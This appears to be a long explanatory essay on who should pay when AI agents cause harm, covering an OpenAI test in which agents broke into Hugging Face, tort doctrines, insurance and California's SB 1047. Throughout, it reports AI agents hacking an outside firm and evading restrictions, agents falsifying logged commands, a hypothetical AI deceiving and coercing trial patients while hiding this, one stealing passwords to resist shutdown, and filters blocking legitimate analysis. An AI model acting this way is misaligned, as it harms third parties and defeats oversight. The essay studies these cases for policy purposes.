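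The case supports holding whoever operates an agent responsible for what it does. But OpenAI had also turned off safeguards, designed the isolated environment and received warnings. A travel agency that rents an agent to compare hotel prices would have done none of those things. If the agent broke into a hotel's booking system to get the prices, the OpenAI case would not settle what the agency should owe.

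OpenAI's follow-up tests show how much the operator's choices can matter. Running the models with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT normally uses could reduce their tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. If the same drop had applied in July, the normal set-up would have prevented at least 99 per cent of such break-ins, by the formula used for the tenant's sensor.

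Training can still account for more than 1 per cent of the responsibility. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training reinforced it. A model trained differently might not have broken out either, so both choices could have been necessary for the harm. When the travel agency uses ChatGPT, the developer provides the surrounding software as well as the model, so the agency has much less control than OpenAI had over its own test.

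### The employee who isn't there

If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been vicariously liable, no matter how carefully it had hired and trained that person. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that vicarious liability doesn't cover an AI agent's actions, because the agent has no legal duties to breach. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless and that their carelessness caused the damage.

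Weil thought this would be difficult. The victim's best argument was that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards, but there are good reasons to test a model without them. A court would also have to decide what counts as reasonable care in training and containing such a model. That is hard because even developers cannot verify that a model will behave as intended, and the defendant holds most of the evidence.

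The claim looks stronger now than when he made it in July, before OpenAI published its technical report. A jury could ask why OpenAI let the June run continue and why it resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. It could also ask why OpenAI did not monitor these tests with a system it already had, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The older version might have done worse, because OpenAI has improved the system since July using what it learned from the attack. Even so, extending an existing safeguard is the kind of inexpensive precaution that Hand's formula favours.

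Weil also considers what would happen if the law did give AI systems duties like those of employees. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm by using too much force at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the first bouncer because they were pursuing the high score OpenAI had asked for, so OpenAI would probably be liable.

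A company would probably not be liable, though, if its agent pursued an unintended goal it had acquired in training. If the travel agency's agent stole passwords to keep running after the agency tried to shut it down, it would have abandoned the job, like the second bouncer. This is a serious weakness in the employee comparison, because victims would lose their claim in the cases where the developer had least control over what it had built.

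The two are also hard to distinguish. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting information for the group. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that such agents were no longer doing their assigned job, while Hugging Face's could reply that the group as a whole was still trying to pass the test.

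### Tigers, dynamite and reasonable care

These problems lead Weil to the rule for keepers of wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, no matter how strong the cage was or what the tiger intended. The rule covers only harm from the traits that make tigers dangerous, so a visitor who slips on the keeper's wet floor still has to prove carelessness.

Weil would apply strict liability of this kind to the development of the most advanced AI. He argues that OpenAI's precautions, which included written rules of conduct, training to follow them and an isolated test environment, were not obviously careless but still failed. Risk that remains after reasonable care is the usual reason for strict liability. The later reports make the breach a less clear example, because better monitoring and an earlier halt might have prevented it. But they also show how long a victim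 might have to argue about whether a developer took reasonable care.

Porcaro reaches a similar conclusion by comparing advanced AI with blasting and nuclear waste. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to master the latest research before deciding who pays. He admits that courts have traditionally identified such "ultrahazardous" activities by their risk of injury or property damage, whereas Hugging Face suffered a data breach. He thinks judges could extend the doctrine to data breaches, especially when hacking has physical consequences, and that state legislatures could do so directly.

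Calo doubts that judges will go that far, but he told Axios that negligence law can still push developers towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

Choi prefers negligence for a different reason. He wants courts to examine the people who design, test and maintain AI instead of treating it as if it had a life of its own. Strict liability is useful when a company knows how to reduce harm but needs a reason to do so. If developers don't know how to reduce harm at a reasonable cost, he argues, strict liability works only as a penalty. He concedes that people who think AI is not ready for public use should still favour strict liability, since a penalty would discourage release.

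Choi suggests that a field with so little agreement on good practice should be held to the standard courts apply to doctors, under which a defendant is liable only for departing from an established custom. This would protect developers who take different but respectable approaches, but it would also make the victim's case depend on the habits of a young industry. If every large developer tested hacking agents without reading their reasoning, OpenAI's failure to read it would be customary. Choi answers that courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices, but somebody may have to be injured before a practice becomes obviously unacceptable.

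The breach also suggests that developers could have done more than pay the penalty. OpenAI had a monitoring tool and was using it elsewhere. A company that knew it would have to pay for any escape would have a strong reason to look for gaps in its monitoring in advance.

Strict liability also gives companies less reason to avoid looking for dangers, as a reader argued in the comments on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a July 2026 forum post. A company would owe the same amount whether or not it had studied its model's risks.

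The case for strict liability is strongest for activities like OpenAI's test, in which a company deliberately ran capable hacking agents without their usual safeguards. Like blasting, such tests are run by few companies and endanger people who have no part in them. The case is much weaker for a business using an agent to draft letters, and a legislature could treat the two differently.

### Whose intention counts?

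Hacking laws create a separate difficulty because most of them depend on someone's state of mind. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Weil notes, covers those who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. That requirement is an obstacle here because no person at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue's view that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but a hacker can break the law without malice, and people have gone to prison for break-ins they considered harmless.

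On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI under California law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that employees caused the access either with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", which generally means suspecting the truth and deliberately choosing not to confirm it. OpenAI's published account fits carelessness better, because its staff investigated the earlier activity, closed the routes they found and told the maker of the server software about the flaw before restarting the tests.

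LASST was not a victim of the hack but says it suffered harm because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's highest court accepted a similar kind of loss in a medical association's suit against an insurer in 2023. The group wants a court order to prevent further break-ins, but the order would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

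The suit also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. The law responds to a concern that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to machines that learn and act by themselves, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025). The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* covers users as well as developers, so neither the travel agency nor OpenAI could use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

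AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the machine, but the victim must still prove every part of the claim. If a law requires knowledge, OpenAI can argue that nobody there knew what the agents were doing. That argument disputes whether the plaintiff has proved the claim, rather than admitting the claim and blaming the machine. A judge might treat the two as the same when no human was watching, but the wording of AB 316 does not require it.

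AB 316 may change ordinary negligence cases less than its supporters hope. Choi had already argued in 2024 that courts would not be persuaded by a developer's claim that its own AI was an independent actor. If a developer releases something volatile without proper controls, it is enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. AB 316 mainly adds certainty, because a company can no longer spend months litigating whether its AI acted independently. The law does not decide whether the developer or the user should pay.

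*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a more radical solution to the intent problem. A court would ask whether the AI itself had the necessary intention and, if so, treat the company as if it had acted with that intention. The agents' written reasoning would provide plenty of evidence, though some of it might conflict. Some agents knew they were attacking an outside company, but Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

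The author wants this rule to cover criminal liability too. Critics in the comments replied that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one ordinary employee's isolated crime, so the comparison with employees would lead to few convictions. One suggested the law on farm animals as a better guide. A farmer whose cattle damage a neighbour's crops has to pay for the damage but has not committed the crime of deliberate trespass.

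### Would liable users buy more obedient AI?

Liable users can choose more obedient AI, as Buterin predicts, only if they are able to recognise it.

Suppose one agent does something unlawful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a better one does so in 1 of every 100,000, and each incident costs the user $200,000. A travel agency that gives its agent 1,000 tasks a year should expect incidents to cost it an average of $20,000 a year with the worse agent and $2,000 with the better one. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $18,000 a year more for the better agent.

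But even with the worse agent, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a year without an incident, compared with 99 per cent for the better one, so it learns very little from a year without one. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent's incident rate was below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tasks without an incident. At 1,000 tasks a year that would take 30 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

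A trial run might not reveal the danger either. OpenAI's problems occurred mostly in tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and a travel agency would test an agent on ordinary bookings. The agent's logs could also mislead the agency. METR found that agents had falsified some of their recorded commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI knew far more about its models than any customer could, and it still misjudged what they would do.

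Customers who can't tell the two agents apart won't pay more for the better one, so its developer earns nothing for the extra care. The developer could promise to pay any damages its customers owe. That promise would cost about $2,000 a year per customer for the better agent and $20,000 for the worse one, so it would be a believable sign of quality. Buterin's incentive would then work, but only because the developer had accepted liability. Independent tests could also help, without shifting liability, if they included impossible tasks and resembled the way customers use the agent.

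User liability does encourage some precautions that require no judgement about the model. The agency can withhold passwords, cap spending and make the agent ask before it logs in anywhere new. An approval step would probably have protected the stranger at the head of the gym's waiting list. Such precautions are less reliable with the most capable agents, since OpenAI's agents got around restrictions that specialists had designed.

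### The operator or the trainer?

A rule that holds whoever runs the agent responsible has to define who that is. If the travel agency subscribes to Claude, both the agency and Anthropic might count as running it. Under the forum post's proposal, the company that deploys the model is responsible, so Anthropic would answer for Claude even on computers rented from Google, and a private person would answer for an open model they ran at home. When a reader objected that paying subscribers are the ones running Claude, the author replied that subscribers should answer for crimes they request, and Anthropic should answer for crimes Claude commits while carrying out an innocent request.

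The wild-animal rule also makes the operator liable, because American law holds an animal's owner or keeper liable, not the breeder who sold it. The developer of a hosted model is still its keeper, since the model stays on the developer's computers and customers only give it instructions. The developer of an open-weight model is more like a breeder, which is a reason to hesitate before making that developer strictly liable for everything users' copies do.

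One reason to hold the developer liable is that it can correct dangerous behaviour for all its customers at once, while the travel agency cannot retrain the agent. But the developer does not choose the task or the accounts the agent can use, and it may respond by making its models refuse more requests. Such refusals can block legitimate work. When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, safety filters blocked their requests because the material looked like hacking, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

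Weil describes a compromise in bills introduced in Rhode Island and New York. The bills rest on the principle that someone should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. The developer would pay, even if it had been careful, when neither the user nor a company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it. A travel agency that let its agent read only public websites would owe nothing for the break-in, but one that gave the agent a hotel employee's password and ignored an earlier warning would be at fault.

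This compromise differs from Buterin's order, in which the user pays first. It also gives up part of the benefit that Hay and Spier found in charging users, because careful users would have no reason of their own to run a risky agent less often. A model's host can restore much of that incentive by including expected damages in the price of each task. The host can also see more of what its agents do than most customers can, so the compromise suits hosted agents that cause unrequested harm better than user-first liability does.

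The argument for starting with the user remains stronger for an open-weight model, because the user also chooses the software and restrictions around it.

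## What if the harm is larger than anyone can pay or insure?

The brain-damaged tenant could try to collect her $10 million from a large developer if the property manager had no money. But suppose someone uses an AI system to make a virus that kills a million people. If courts valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. A user with $50,000 could pay one dollar in every 200 million. A developer worth $1 trillion on the stock market could in theory pay a tenth, but its shares would probably collapse as soon as investors learned what had happened.

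When the harm is that large, users, deployers and developers all lack the money to pay for it, and suing them together doesn't help much. Weil estimates, in the discussion under his research summary *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that joint and several liability would raise the largest payable loss by less than a factor of ten. He also points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could still stop the legal system from working.

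The problem begins well before the harm exceeds what anyone can pay, because a developer that can pay at most $20 billion loses the same amount whether its model does $100 billion of harm or $10 trillion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios in which nobody could compensate the victims. People who find such scenarios far-fetched will disagree, but if he is right, ordinary damages fail to account for most of the expected harm, whoever is liable.

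### Charging for the catastrophe in a smaller accident

Weil proposes charging for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, while there is still someone to pay. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do something far worse. Suppose the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is then $2 billion, so each patient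 would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

This charges too little unless the smaller accident was bound to happen. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is

$10 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1 billion

The developer should expect to pay that much when it decides whether to release the model. But if there is only a 1-in-100 chance of a smaller, compensable accident, the court has to add 100 times as much when one occurs:

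$1 billion ÷ 1/100 = $100 billion

If the court added only $1 billion, the developer would expect to pay $10 million, which is 1 per cent of the risk it imposed on other people.

Weil sets out a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $1 billion. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is all the compensable harm that the defendant should have expected to cause. If the accident injures one person and costs $10 million, CP is $10 million and CT is 1 per cent of that, or $100,000. The formula then multiplies N by 100 and gives $100 billion. Later in the same post, Weil describes CT as the harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $10 million and the result is only $1 billion, so only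 the first reading produces damages large enough to deter.

The last term measures how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. EP is high if precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average for all compensable harms. If the best way to prevent an accident were to put a warning label on a robot, EP would be close to zero and the plaintiff would get almost nothing extra.

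### What a court would need

The method works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. Weil says that with 1,000 such "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that 10 would probably be too few. The example has 100 warning shots, so if the developer and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion for each, courts can charge for only $2 trillion of the $10 trillion.

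Someone also has to sue before a court can award damages. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a warning of worse accidents, but Hugging Face has not sued, so no court has been able to make OpenAI pay for the greater harm that might have happened. If only half of such accidents led to a judgment, the damages in those cases would have to double to $200 billion.

Companies might also learn to prevent the warning shots without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this problem and relies on the EP term to solve it, because a precaution that does nothing to reduce that risk should not reduce the punitive damages. But a jury would then have to know which precautions would have worked against a disaster that never happened.

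N is even harder to estimate. Weil suggests that testers such as METR list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether the system is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. A tenfold error would change the damages from $100 billion to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. But his own formula weakens this reply, because it measures the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at release. The jury may therefore use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise their probability.

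Punitive damages this large also face legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, and $100 billion is 10,000 times the ordinary damages in the example, far above the Supreme Court's usual limit of nine times. Weil would prefer legislators to act. They could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the limit on the ratio, which comes from the Constitution. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that even if courts allowed such awards, they would send companies a vague and noisy signal about which risks to reduce.

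It would make sense for courts to charge a user in this way only if the user were very large and its own decision had created much of the risk, as when an electricity company lets an untested agent control a national grid. In the clinical trial, the drug company is the user, and a large one might be able to pay $2 billion. But almost no user could pay $100 billion, and most have little influence on whether a model has dangerous tendencies.

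### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance could supply some of the missing money. An insurer can cover a risk if it can estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be, and if losses rarely happen to many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of an AI accident costing $1 million. If the accidents are independent, about 100 businesses will claim in a typical year, and more than 130 almost never will. The insurer can collect a little over $100 million in premiums and be fairly sure it can pay every claim. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing for everyone at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

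In AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. California's SB 1047 would have treated a harm of about that size as critical. Kalinich worries instead about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate how likely that is.

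### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In filings that became public in November 2025, the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

In January 2026, the company that drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market published exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing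 an exclusion doesn't mean an insurer has added it to customers' policies, and a lawyer told Jergler that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would do so.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. If the property manager's general liability policy had contained the broadest exclusion, the insurer would probably not have paid for the tenant's brain damage. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that a business may renew its policy without noticing that it now covers less. Victims would then recover less from liable users, because more of those users could not pay.

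Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI. Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* quotes the head of the AI insurer Testudo as saying the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells such insurance, so he has an interest in saying there is demand for it.

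Cyber insurers have also begun to promise cover for AI, though often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some policies exclude a single AI failure that hits many customers, which is the correlated loss that Kalinich described. They may also not pay for an agent's mistakes. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the databases of the company PocketOS. A policy that covers break-ins might not apply, because the agent used valid login details.

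Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might be too large to insure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its prospectus as saying that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover such a loss. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this is not a forecast. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance had already failed to cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A $10 trillion loss would be more than 6,000 times larger than that settlement.

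### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover it alone. This would give a more cautious party a say in the release, which matters if the developer's managers are too optimistic about their own product.

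But compulsory insurance would not make anyone pay for the whole risk. Suppose the law requires $5 billion of cover against the 1-in-10,000 catastrophe. The insurer's expected payment is $500,000, although the expected harm is $1 billion. The insurer would charge more than $500,000 because the estimate is uncertain. But it would gain nothing from a precaution that cut the loss from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, because it would owe $5 billion either way. Adding Weil's punitive damages would help only if insurers could cover them, and some states, including California and New York, generally forbid such coverage.

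Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' safety demands outweigh this moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. In other cases they have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout concludes that insurers do the most good with catastrophic risks to people who aren't the insured company's customers, because the market does little to discipline the company over those risks.

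For advanced AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer for a few large developers, preferably one they own together. A single insurer would not have to lower its standards to compete. It would cover only catastrophes, and a developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. Trout doesn't expect this to happen without legislation. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though he says it did not fund the research.

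A start-up that this insurer turned down could not legally release its model, and the insurer's owners would be the start-up's competitors. An open-weight model would be particularly hard to insure, because the developer cannot withdraw it after a danger is discovered. Anyone who shares Buterin's worry about a few companies controlling AI should find this arrangement more troubling than ordinary developer liability.

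### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor operator's insurance pays the victims of an accident, even if another company supplied the faulty part. If the damage exceeds that policy, all the other operators must contribute, up to a fixed amount for each reactor. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability. Congress has to decide what to do about any further loss.

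*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes something similar for AI. The developer of an advanced model would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers could use all their capacity to cover one defendant instead of insuring everyone in the supply chain. Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company's assets already limit what it can pay.

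The comparison with nuclear power does not clearly favour holding the developer liable, because a nuclear operator runs a reactor that somebody else designed and so is more like a user or deployer. Holding operators liable is reasonable in the nuclear industry because they are few and easy to find. AI has millions of users, so a similar scheme would have to concentrate liability on developers, or on deployers large enough to insure.

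Weil rejects the model for AI because the model is designed mainly to compensate victims. Regulators can rely on safety rules for the part of a reactor's risk above the cap because engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of a very capable AI system. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also notes that a cap does not limit the harm itself. A $16 billion fund would pay 0.16 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

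Pooling could still improve safety by giving developers a reason to watch one another. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make leading AI companies share any damages that one of them could not pay, with riskier companies paying more. But it suggests measuring risk partly by computing power and AI revenue, which reflect a company's size more than how careful it is. Pool members would also have good reason to support rules that kept out newcomers.

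Some people in the AI industry want the government to pay for the largest losses, according to Hindustan Times. If the government charged nothing for this cover, developers would have even less reason to avoid such losses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* therefore proposes charging developers a fee based on risk and spending the money on research into reducing that risk. The money would be distributed through quadratic financing, a method Buterin helped devise that gives more matching funds to a project with many small contributors than to one with a few large ones. This would spread control over the research budget, but officials would still set each developer's fee.

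### Would liability make developers look away?

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, objects in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability can discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. If a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, a worrying result could become evidence against it, as OpenAI's own monitoring did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Makers of other dangerous products have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators often require them to test anyway. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing for AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies, so everyone else depends on them to discover the risks.

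Strict liability would only partly help, because evidence of recklessness could still lead to punitive damages. Weil's proposal could make the problem worse, because an internal memo that put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would be a plaintiff's best evidence for an extra $100 billion in damages.

Ramakrishnan also warns that a company facing ruin may take larger risks. If it expects the court ruling on its first disaster to bankrupt it, it has little to lose from a second, and rushing out a more powerful model might earn enough to save it.

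Partly for these reasons, he prefers negligence to strict liability. A company that could be bankrupted has more reason to be careful if care could help it avoid liability. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and has a choice of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Company's expected cost under strict liability |
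|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme because it can lose only its $5 billion. Negligence does better if courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the company then pays $50 million, owes nothing after a disaster and saves $10 million compared with the basic programme. But under Hand's formula, reasonable care is the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If courts insisted on it, the company would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it would choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy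 because that would be cheaper. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence.

He therefore wants rules that apply before any harm occurs. The law would require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give officials or independent experts the power to check. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic has also asked for mandatory checks. Ramakrishnan considers ways to correct liability instead, such as extra damages for companies that failed to investigate and personal liability for directors who did not hire independent investigators, but he doubts they would be enough.

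Weil partly answers this by including in his formula the risks that a developer should have known about, so a company could not reduce its damages by refusing to look for them. That works if an expert can show later what a proper test would have found, which is easier for a known danger than for a new one. His doubts about regulators' knowledge matter less here, because Ramakrishnan's rules mainly require developers to investigate and don't depend on officials already knowing which safeguards work.

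The best reply to Ramakrishnan is compulsory insurance. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake will ask for test results before it issues a policy, so a developer that refuses to look for risks can't get insured and can't release its model. But this is a check made before any harm occurs, and Weil calls it a hybrid of liability and regulation. To cover a case like OpenAI's, the requirement would also have to apply before training or internal testing, not just before release. The two professors still disagree about who should do the checking, but neither relies on lawsuits alone for a loss that nobody can pay.

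### What user liability can still do

Buterin's argument about the average customer fails at this scale. Suppose a business worth $100 million has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe with its AI system. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the business can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 a year. It would pay no more than that for a safeguard that removed the danger completely. Customers like this give a developer no reason to spend money preventing catastrophes.

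User liability can still help indirectly when the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also limit larger ones. A company afraid of paying for a deleted database may refuse to give its agent administrator passwords, which would also leave a rogue agent with less access. This protection is limited because OpenAI's agents found some of the passwords they needed on their own.

Liability has a larger role for the few users who connect AI to something dangerous, such as a power grid or a laboratory that handles deadly viruses. Like nuclear operators, they are easy to identify, have money and decide what the system can control. The law could require them to buy insurance and pass inspections before they switch the system on. For everyone else, Buterin's own fallback, a pause button for industrial AI hardware, is more promising than a lawsuit because it does not depend on anyone's ability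 to pay.

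## What did the fight over California's SB 1047 settle about developer liability?

In 2024, California came close to enacting SB 1047, which combined safety checks before a catastrophe with liability after one. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have applied to developers of the largest AI models. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Lawmakers had amended the bill at least six times since May, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), so people sometimes criticised provisions it no longer contained.

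### Which models and harms the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version Newsom vetoed, covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million worth of computing. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting someone else's model would have had no duties under the bill.

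Even for the largest models, the bill's safety duties concerned only "critical harm." This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A catch-all clause added other harms of comparable severity.

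The brain-damaged tenant's injury and the fake images of Ashley St. Clair would not have qualified. The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like the bill's description of an unsupervised model committing a crime, but nobody has reported damage close to $500 million.

### What developers and cloud companies had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for critical harm. Before releasing the model or putting it to practical use, the developer had to run those tests, keep detailed records of them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. From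 2026, it also needed a yearly outside audit.

Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* sums up most of this as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That slightly understates what the bill required, because a company could have faithfully followed a poor policy and still failed to take reasonable care.

Some of these duties began before training, so they would have applied to a large model its developer never meant to release, like the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. This would have partly filled the gap Weil sees in most AI regulation.

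The shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled. A company that had published a model's parameters did not have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers.

The bill also required operators of computing clusters to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The checks did not apply to people who used chatbots. Operators had to collect each customer's identity, payment details, email address and telephone number, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. They also had to log the customer's IP addresses, keep records for seven years and be able to cut off the customer's computing.

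A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Buterin fears this kind of check, but the checks applied only to customers buying more than $10 million worth of computing. The operator could also ask companies for corporate contact details instead of an individual employee's.

### Who could sue, and for how much

The bill gave the power to sue developers over unsafe models to the attorney general. It created no new claim for victims. The attorney general had to prove that the developer had violated the bill, and could then seek several remedies:

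- If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, on or after 1 January 2026, the court could impose a civil penalty. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a later violation.
- The court could award damages, and also punitive damages under California's ordinary rules.
- It could order the developer to do something or stop doing it, even before anyone was hurt.

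For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, or 2 per cent of the $500 million in damage at which a cyberattack counted as a critical harm. Damages would have been a much stronger deterrent because the bill did not cap them. Penalties would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund, but the bill did not specify who would receive damages.

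Under SB 1047, a developer would have been liable for harm caused by its model only if it had also violated the bill. Many people believed instead that developers would have to pay whenever someone misused their models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) came close to this view when it reported that the attorney general could hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm. But a developer could also have been liable for a model it no longer controlled, if it had been careless before publishing it.

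Suppose an extremist uses a covered model to attack a power grid and causes $600 million in damage. If the developer had skipped the tests that would have revealed the danger, the attorney general would have a good case. The developer would owe nothing under the bill if it had tested thoroughly and added sensible safeguards, and the extremist got round them in a way nobody could reasonably have prevented. It would also owe nothing if the model had supplied only information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. A fraudster who used the same model to steal $30,000 would not have caused a critical harm, and the bill gave developers no duty to prevent ordinary fraud.

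To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could not have defended itself just by showing that its rivals were no more careful.

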